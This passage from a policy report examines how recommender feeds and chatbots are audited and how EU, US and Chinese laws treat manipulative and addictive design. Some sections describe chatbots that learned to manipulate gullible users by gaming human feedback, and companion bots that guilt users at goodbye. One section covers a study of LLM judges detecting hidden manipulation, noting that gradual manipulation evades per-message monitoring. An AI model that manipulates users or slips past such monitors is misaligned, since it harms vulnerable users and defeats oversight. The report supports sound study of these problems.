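Outside researchers can investigate patterns that no single user could see. They can run automated test accounts and control how each one behaves to find out how a feed responds. Kaplan and colleagues made this method more precise by replaying one account's network traffic to create others with the same history. If two copies then behave differently and their feeds diverge by more than chance would explain, the difference in behaviour caused the divergence. This technique could test whether a feed shows more distressing videos to accounts that linger on them late at night.

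But researchers can't use test accounts to learn how a system affects people's moods or sleep, and the accounts follow only the scripts that researchers think of. Amnesty International therefore combined its tests of TikTok with the experiences of young people and bereaved parents, as Dittmer describes.

Data donation shows what happened to real people. Volunteers download their records from a company or install software that records what they see, then share the results. Dash and colleagues' study of 80 people's ChatGPT histories used this method, as did the study that inferred volunteers' traits from their Facebook advertisements. Donated data can reveal stored inferences and long-run patterns of exposure. They can't show what a volunteer would have seen if she had behaved differently, and they rarely include the scores a system used to choose what to show her. Small samples may also miss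 the people a system mistreats. If it mistreats 2 per cent of its users, a random sample of 80 has about a one in five chance of including none of them.

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data directly from the largest platforms. The first covers public data, such as posts and their view counts. The second lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data to study risks to society and the measures against them. These data could include company experiments, which come closest to showing whether a change in ranking affected people and whether the company kept the change because engagement rose.

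*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) shows what internal records add, although it was not an Article 40 study. It used six months of logs from a news app to compare users' stated interests, the articles the app recommended and the articles people opened. The researchers could also tell whether someone reached an article through a recommendation, a search or a notification. An outsider who saw only the clicks might credit the recommender with all of them. The researchers changed nothing in the app, so their data can't show whether its recommendations changed anyone's interests.

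A formal right of access may not give researchers usable data. On 24 October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data, according to PPC Land's *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act*. A summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, *TikTok and Meta found to have breached DSA*, says researchers were left with partial or unreliable data.

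### Why a harmful system can pass an audit

Even with good data, an auditor who looks at averages can miss harm to a small group. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice in 90 per cent of its conversations with gullible users and in none of the others. If 2 per cent of conversations are with gullible users, about 1.8 per cent of conversations in a random sample will contain harmful advice, which could pass for occasional error. Tests that contain no signs of gullibility may find no harm, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Comparing the two groups would expose the problem, but the auditor has to know which groups to compare. Testing with copied accounts that differ in one cue at a time would help if someone thinks of the right cue.

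Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested whether language models can check a chatbot's replies for "hidden intentions", meaning covert agendas that steer what people think or do. They defined ten kinds, including emotional manipulation, undisclosed promotion of products and false claims of consensus. They generated replies to 4,000 prompts, half of which triggered a hidden intention, and asked other models to judge them. The judges were told which kind to look for in one version of the test and given only a general description of manipulation in another.

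When half the replies were manipulative and the judge knew what to look for, GPT-4.1 caught 88 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the rest, so about nine in ten of its flags were right. Real manipulation is probably much rarer, and the proportion of correct flags, called precision, depends on how common it is:

precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

TPR is the share of manipulative replies that the judge flags, FPR is the share of non-manipulative replies that it flags, and π is the share of all replies that are manipulative. The table applies the study's average error rates to 10,000 replies, 100 of them manipulative.

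| Judge | Manipulative replies caught | Innocent replies flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, told what to look for | 88 | 990 | 8.2% |
| GPT-4.1, general description | 80 | 1,881 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4, general description | 73 | 990 | 6.9% |
| o3, general description | 48 | 297 | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, general description | 98 | 6,534 | 1.5% |

The newer GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulation. Giving the judges all ten definitions at once helped only partly, and o3 still missed a third of the cases. The replies in the test were unusually easy to judge, because each showed its hidden intention openly in a single message. A chatbot that gradually makes users dependent on it might never write a reply that looks manipulative by itself.

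The study may exaggerate the difficulty in other ways. Some false alarms were correct detections of a different kind of hidden intention. The ten kinds include excessive caution and insecure code, which many people would not call manipulation. A judge with low precision can also still be useful. In the table's first row, a human reviewer would find one manipulative reply in every 12 flagged, compared with one in 100 chosen at random. That could be enough to show that a system manipulates people, though not to block each manipulative reply automatically. Srivastav and colleagues recommend combining audits aimed at particular groups with audits of whole populations, monitoring and changes to training.

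### Who has to do the work

In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at EDRi, argues that off switches make people responsible for protecting themselves from features that companies design and test to hold their attention. She compares off switches to cookie banners, which companies made hard to navigate. People are also most vulnerable when they are exhausted, distressed or lonely, which is when they are least likely to look for a setting. In a public consultation, 58 per cent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be off until users chose them. Respondents to a consultation are not a random sample, but the experiment on defaults supports her view that the default setting matters.

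Some people want better controls. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* disputes the claim that users won't bother with them, citing a study in which participants told a recommender in ordinary words what they wanted to see. A control that only a few people use can still be valuable to them. It can also help everyone else, because a feed without profiling gives researchers a comparison for the profiled one.

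The stronger reply is that other safeguards depend on disclosure. Regulators can't judge whether a safer default works without data on how people use it, and a limit on influence is hard to enforce if nobody outside the company can measure that influence. Srivastav and colleagues point out that bans on manipulative AI likewise assume someone can reliably detect manipulation. Chapman and Steinberg want platforms to publish the internal metrics and tests behind their safety claims. The public learned only through lawsuits how few minutes TikTok's screen-time tools saved. Publishing such results would be the company's job and would require no effort from users.

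## Laws against manipulative and addictive design

An off switch or a dashboard protects only the people who use it. Legislators can also ban a practice, or require companies to look for harm and reduce it. These laws differ in what they forbid, what someone has to prove and who can bring a case. The differences matter most when the harm comes from behaviour that a system learned without anyone planning it.

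The night-time feed from the first section is a useful test case. It learned to show one viewer distressing videos late at night because they kept her watching, and she now sleeps badly. Suppose she is an adult, the feed belongs to one of the largest platforms, and nobody at the company intended or noticed the pattern.

| Law | Status | What someone must show | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
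| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | In force | An interface deceives or manipulates users, or impairs their free choice | European Commission for the largest platforms, national regulators for others |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | In force, largest platforms only | The company failed to assess or reduce a risk properly | European Commission |
| AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Distorted behaviour, and significant harm that happened or was reasonably likely | National authorities and, in some cases, the Commission's AI Office |
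| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Proposed November 2026 | An interface is likely to deceive or manipulate | National consumer authorities, or the Commission in large cross-border cases |
| KIDS Act, Article 9 | Proposed September 2026 | A design is intended or likely to encourage excessive use by minors | Mostly the same bodies as the Digital Services Act |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976 | Passed in 2024 | A minor got a personalised feed without a parent's consent | State attorneys general |
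| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | A companion chatbot lacked a required notice or safeguard | Injured users, through the courts |
| China's rules on recommendation algorithms | In force since March 2022 | An algorithm leads users into addiction or overspending | Internet regulator and other agencies |

### The Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids online platforms to design, organise or run their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article doesn't mention intent. Its examples, such as asking people to reconsider a choice they have already made or making a service harder to leave than to join, concern buttons and menus.

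The article also has a large exception for practices that EU law on data protection or unfair commercial practices already covers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls this a deliberate gap in the DSA. To use Article 25 against the night-time feed, a regulator would have to argue that a ranking is part of an interface, that videos the viewer can plainly see are manipulating her, and that the exception doesn't apply.

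Articles 34 and 35 suit the case better. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, including their algorithms, at least once a year. These risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them, such as testing and changing a recommender system. A platform breaches these articles by failing to assess the risks or act on them, so the Commission doesn't have to show that anyone intended the harm. The Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta, described earlier, follow this approach. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (Isola, 2026) reports that the Commission has also opened proceedings against Shein, an online shop, over features that reward users' activity with points.

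The night-time pattern would hardly be a systemic risk if it affected only one viewer, but if it affected one in 200 users on a platform with 100 million, it would keep half a million people up. The company would then have a weak defence if it had never checked how its ranking changes late at night, because it had a duty to check. If it had checked carefully and taken reasonable measures, it could comply even if some people still slept badly.

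The DSA has been slow to work. The Commission opened its case on TikTok's addictive design in February 2024 and took two years to reach preliminary findings. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that the DSA's scope and enforcement are insufficient to prevent harmful design. Most games and companion apps, for example, are too small or are not the type of service that Articles 34 and 35 cover.

Article 28 of the DSA also requires platforms to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. The Commission's non-binding guidelines on the article, published in July 2025, advise platforms to turn off autoplay, streaks and push notifications by default. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, they also advise platforms to give more weight to what children explicitly say they want than to what their behaviour suggests. This advice is unusual because it concerns what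 a recommender learns from as well as what appears on the screen.

### The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation since February 2025. It defines AI broadly enough to include software that learns to make recommendations, so it can apply to a feed. Under Article 5(1)(a), a system is illegal if it meets four conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive".
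2. Its objective or its effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has no condition about techniques or informed decisions, but it still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. Fines for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

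The Act can apply to manipulation that a system learned by accident, even though the word "purposefully" seems to rule this out. The second condition covers effects as well as objectives, and under the Act's preamble a company need not have intended the harm. The Commission also accepts in its 2025 guidelines that a system can pick up manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, for instance by gaming the human feedback used in training. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to manipulate simulated users in this way. A company can still defend itself by showing that the harm came from outside factors that it could not reasonably foresee or control.

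The significant-harm threshold is a bigger obstacle for the night-time feed. A few bad nights would probably not meet it, but months of insomnia in someone with depression might. A regulator would also need evidence that the viewer would otherwise have stopped watching. The second ban is unlikely to help, because being tired at midnight is neither a disability nor a social or economic situation. The ban also doesn't list gullibility, which Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to exploit.

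### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a law to replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the directive predates the "attention economy". National parliaments had to write the directive into their own laws, but the act would apply directly in all 27 member states, which would also allow the Commission to enforce it. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet agreed to the proposal.

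Article 10 would forbid interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. It resembles Article 25 of the DSA but would apply to every business with an online interface, including games and chatbots. The word "likely" also lowers the burden of proof, because a regulator wouldn't have to find a user who had actually been deceived. An annex would ban ten dark patterns in all circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that they include fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. The Commission could add others.

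A list can't include a strategy that a feed has yet to learn, so a regulator would have to use the general rules against the night-time feed. The proposal would make this easier in one respect, because it treats the choice to keep using a service as a "transactional decision", which consumer law protects (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). The law would therefore cover the viewer's decision to watch for another hour, even though she bought nothing. *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* argues that the 2005 directive already prohibits the most engaging dark patterns, as a form of undue influence. If so, the new act would partly spell out what was already illegal.

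The proposal also has a broader test of vulnerability. Besides age and disability, it covers any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a person's judgement. A recent bereavement might qualify, but ordinary tiredness probably wouldn't.

### Limits on profiling

Articles 12 and 13 of the proposal concern behavioural profiles. Article 12 would forbid advertising based on profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive data such as health or political opinions. Article 13 would forbid personalised prices that are reasonably likely to harm a consumer if the trader knows with the same certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Neither article would oblige traders to collect more data to find out whether a consumer is a minor or vulnerable.

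This standard of knowledge could fail to cover much of the problem. In the earlier example of high-pressure selling, showing the offer was profitable even when the user was probably not vulnerable. If the offer were a personalised price, the company could profit from vulnerable people without being reasonably certain that any of them was vulnerable. A model trained on revenue might never estimate vulnerability at all, so the company would know even less about who was vulnerable.

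The ban on using sensitive data is similarly hard to apply. A user vector can reflect insomnia or low mood without having an entry for health. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data can count as sensitive if they reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, but it is unclear how far that ruling extends to unlabelled numbers that nobody has interpreted.

According to the blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 doesn't contain one. Such a ban might have covered the shoe advertisement in the first section, which software timed for the hour when a tired viewer buys on impulse.

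### The off switch for addictive features

Article 17 of the proposal covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI. Companies would mainly have to let users turn these features off. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) also lists misleading push notifications and reports that the Commission could extend the list.

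The viewer could use this right to stop videos from playing automatically, which might give her a moment to put her phone down. But the ranking would still place distressing videos first whenever she opened the app at night, because Article 17 mostly regulates how a feed delivers videos rather than what it has learned about her.

A breach of any of the new digital rules would automatically count as unfair, so a regulator could act against a missing off switch without proving that anyone had watched too much. In large cross-border cases, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) reports that companies from outside the EU would need a legal representative there. The Commission forecasts that the package will save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, a figure that assigns a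 monetary value to lost time. Nobody has yet measured how much an off switch would save.

### The proposed KIDS Act

The Commission had proposed stricter rules for minors two months earlier. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that both proposals contain the term "addictive design", which had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text.

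Article 9 is the main rule in the KIDS Act, according to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026). It would forbid social media and video-sharing platforms from designing or running their services in a way that is "intended or likely" to make minors use them compulsively or too much. Its examples include autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull minors back, rewards for posting, and penalties for staying away. Other articles would extend safety rules to games, AI companions and general chatbots.

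The proposal would also shift the burden of proof to the largest platforms. LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, reports that these platforms would have to show that their services are safe by design, submit compliance plans and let an independent auditor examine new products. The Commission would have to finish its investigations within 90 days, and fines could reach 6 per cent of global revenue. The act would ban feeds based on profiling and push notifications during sleeping hours.

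If the viewer were 15, the night-time feed would be illegal under these rules simply because it relied on a profile of her. Even without that ban, the word "likely" would cover a strategy that nobody intended, and the company's failure to notice the pattern would count against it. These rules fit the case better than any other law discussed here, but they protect only minors. Galissaire writes that the design rules would apply unless a platform had established that a user was over 18, so an adult who never proved her age might get the same protection.

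Such rules depend on age checks, which have drawbacks. The proposal would generally bar children under 13 from having social media accounts and allow those aged 13 and 14 only limited accounts supervised by a parent. *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the daily limit for the older group as one hour. CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, told Reuters that collecting identity data on this scale would attract criminals. Australia's internet safety regulator has found that teenagers get round that country's ban fairly easily.

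### State laws in the United States

The First Amendment protects speech from government interference, so several American states have regulated how feeds use personal data rather than which videos they may show.

New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, passed in 2024, bars platforms from showing under-18s an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term covers feeds that select or rank posts using information about the user or the user's device, with some exceptions, such as for accounts the user has chosen to follow. The definition doesn't require proof that a feed is medically addictive. Platforms also need a parent's consent to send under-18s notifications about such a feed between midnight and 6 a.m. The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each violation. The law takes effect 180 days after the attorney general issues final rules. She published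 draft rules in September 2025.

California's SB 976, also from 2024, has similar rules. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged it, and a federal appeals court upheld most of it in September 2025. The court found that whether a feed counts as protected speech depends on how it works, so each company would have to bring that challenge itself, with evidence about its own feed. It found the challenge to the law's age checks premature because they don't start until 2027. But it blocked a rule that hid the number of likes from minors by default, because it restricted particular content.

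Either law would make the night-time feed illegal for a 15-year-old whose parents had not agreed to it, whatever the feed had learned. If the parents had agreed, neither law would restrict the distressing videos. The laws do not protect adults.

California's SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to tell people that they are talking to software if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. Users harmed by a violation can sue without waiting for a regulator to act, and can recover their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

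An earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed that rule before passing the bill. A companion chatbot that has learned to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye could therefore comply with the final law as long as it showed the required notices on time.

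### China's rules

China regulates learned strategies more directly. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms forbid companies from using models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and require companies to review their algorithms' results regularly. Users must be able to turn off personalised recommendations and delete the labels a system has attached to them. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the government.

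The duty to review results fits the night-time feed well, because the pattern would appear in the results even though nobody designed it in. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is only 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), though the authorities can also suspend a service's updates. In late 2024 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, began a campaign against several problems with algorithms, including feeds that trap people in a narrow range of content.

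In December 2025 the regulator published draft rules for AI that imitates human personality and interacts with people emotionally. The draft forbids companies to design such services to replace social contact, control users' minds or make them dependent. It also requires chatbots to show a reminder after two hours of continuous use and to let users leave when they ask. The requirement to let users leave would prohibit many of the replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

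The draft also tells companies to assess users' emotions and how dependent they have become, so that the companies can intervene. A company would therefore have to profile users' moods and weaknesses to protect them from manipulation, and it could use those profiles for other purposes. The 2022 rules also require algorithms to promote the values that the state favours, and a government with this much control over feeds can use them to influence people itself.

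### When nobody intended the harm

Most of these laws don't excuse a company just because nobody there meant any harm. The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube rested on negligence, which doesn't require intent to harm either. But some rules depend on what the company knew. The Digital Fairness Act's limit on personalised prices would apply only when a trader is reasonably certain that a consumer is a minor or vulnerable, and until 2027 SB 976 applies only to users whom a platform actually knows to be minors. Under rules like these, a company can benefit from not finding out who its users are, whereas Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the risks their services create.

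Companies may also find it increasingly hard to argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. Albert and colleagues write that manipulative and addictive patterns "predictably stem from the incentives of engagement-driven business models". Simulations and experiments with chatbots support the claim that the general risk is foreseeable. But a company could know that a feed trained on watch time might learn something harmful without knowing that it will show one group of people distressing videos at midnight. No experiment on real users has shown a deployed feed changing people's preferences because doing so raised its reward, so a court would need evidence about the particular system.

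To produce such evidence, the company could stop using the hour of the day in its ranking for a random half of the viewers who seemed to be affected, then compare how late the two halves stayed up and what they said about their sleep. A regulator without access to the platform could not run this test, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the company, as the KIDS Act would.

But no company can prove that its feed harms nobody. A realistic duty would be to test for harm in groups likely to be at risk, keep the results, and let an auditor choose further groups to test. If a company then found the night-time pattern and kept it because watch time was higher, the harm would no longer be unintended.

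### Is "addictive design" too vague?

The American technology think tank ITIF (2026) calls addictive design a "made-up category". Patrick Grady, its head of European technology policy, argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission has no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction. He also objects that a law against "excessive" use could cover any absorbing book or television programme.

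None of these laws requires anyone to be clinically addicted, so the objection about diagnosis is weaker than it sounds. Allcott and colleagues found that many people use social media more than they want to, and a legislator can reasonably act on that. Adaptive ranking also differs from books, which don't record when a reader is tired and change the next chapter accordingly. This distinction doesn't apply to infinite scroll, which is the same for everyone.

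Grady's doubts about the evidence are more convincing for individual features. YouTube's tests showed that autoplay increases watch time, but there is much less public evidence on streaks or endless feeds, and more watching is not the same as harm. If a law lists specific features, companies at least know what to change, whereas a general standard is harder to apply. In *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*, the Spanish regulators AEPD and CNMC say the problem begins when engagement becomes the objective, but that describes almost every feed that depends on advertising.

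### Is ranking a form of speech?

Platforms argue that choosing which posts to show is a protected editorial decision, like a newspaper's choice of front page, and the US Supreme Court accepted much of this argument in 2024. The Court left open whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the platform's own.

Defenders of the state laws reply that they don't tell platforms what to show. Teenagers can still search for any video or follow any account, and the platform can still rank posts by its own standards as long as it doesn't use the teenagers' personal data. The question the Supreme Court left open also affects the night-time feed. If nobody at the company chose to show the viewer distressing videos, the selection is hard to describe as the company's message. A platform that argues in its defence that the system learned the pattern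 on its own may therefore weaken its free-speech claim.

A law that stopped feeds from showing too many distressing videos would be much harder to defend in an American court, because it would single out content by subject. The European Commission has more freedom here, and its findings on TikTok's "rabbit hole effect" concern subjects such as sadness and body image. Someone worried about state control of speech could fairly ask who decides which subjects are harmful.

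### Should users have to opt out?

Critics of Article 17 want addictive features to be off until users choose them. Katarina Barley, a Social Democratic member of the European Parliament, says shifting the responsibility to users isn't enough. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens, warned of a "historic mistake" and noted that the large technology companies had asked for this approach, Ströbele Romero reports.

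Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, replied that many adults like some of these features, such as streaks for sport or language learning, and should be able to choose. She said the off switch would have to be very visible. In its impact assessment, the Commission had considered turning the features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it could disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

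Virkkunen's argument supports giving people a choice, but it doesn't show that the features should be on by default. A language learner who wants a streak could turn it on, and would probably do so more readily than an exhausted viewer would turn autoplay off. TikTok's figures, described earlier, suggest that defaults matter a lot, since very few users switched on the optional screen-time tools. Legislators could set different defaults for different features, such as leaving streaks on and autoplay off.

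Article 29 of the proposal would forbid companies from undermining the new rules through the design of their interfaces, which could stop them from hiding the switch. Domínguez de Olazábal also warns that a company might argue that a feature can't be manipulative if users were free to turn it off. She wants the law to make clear that this is no defence.
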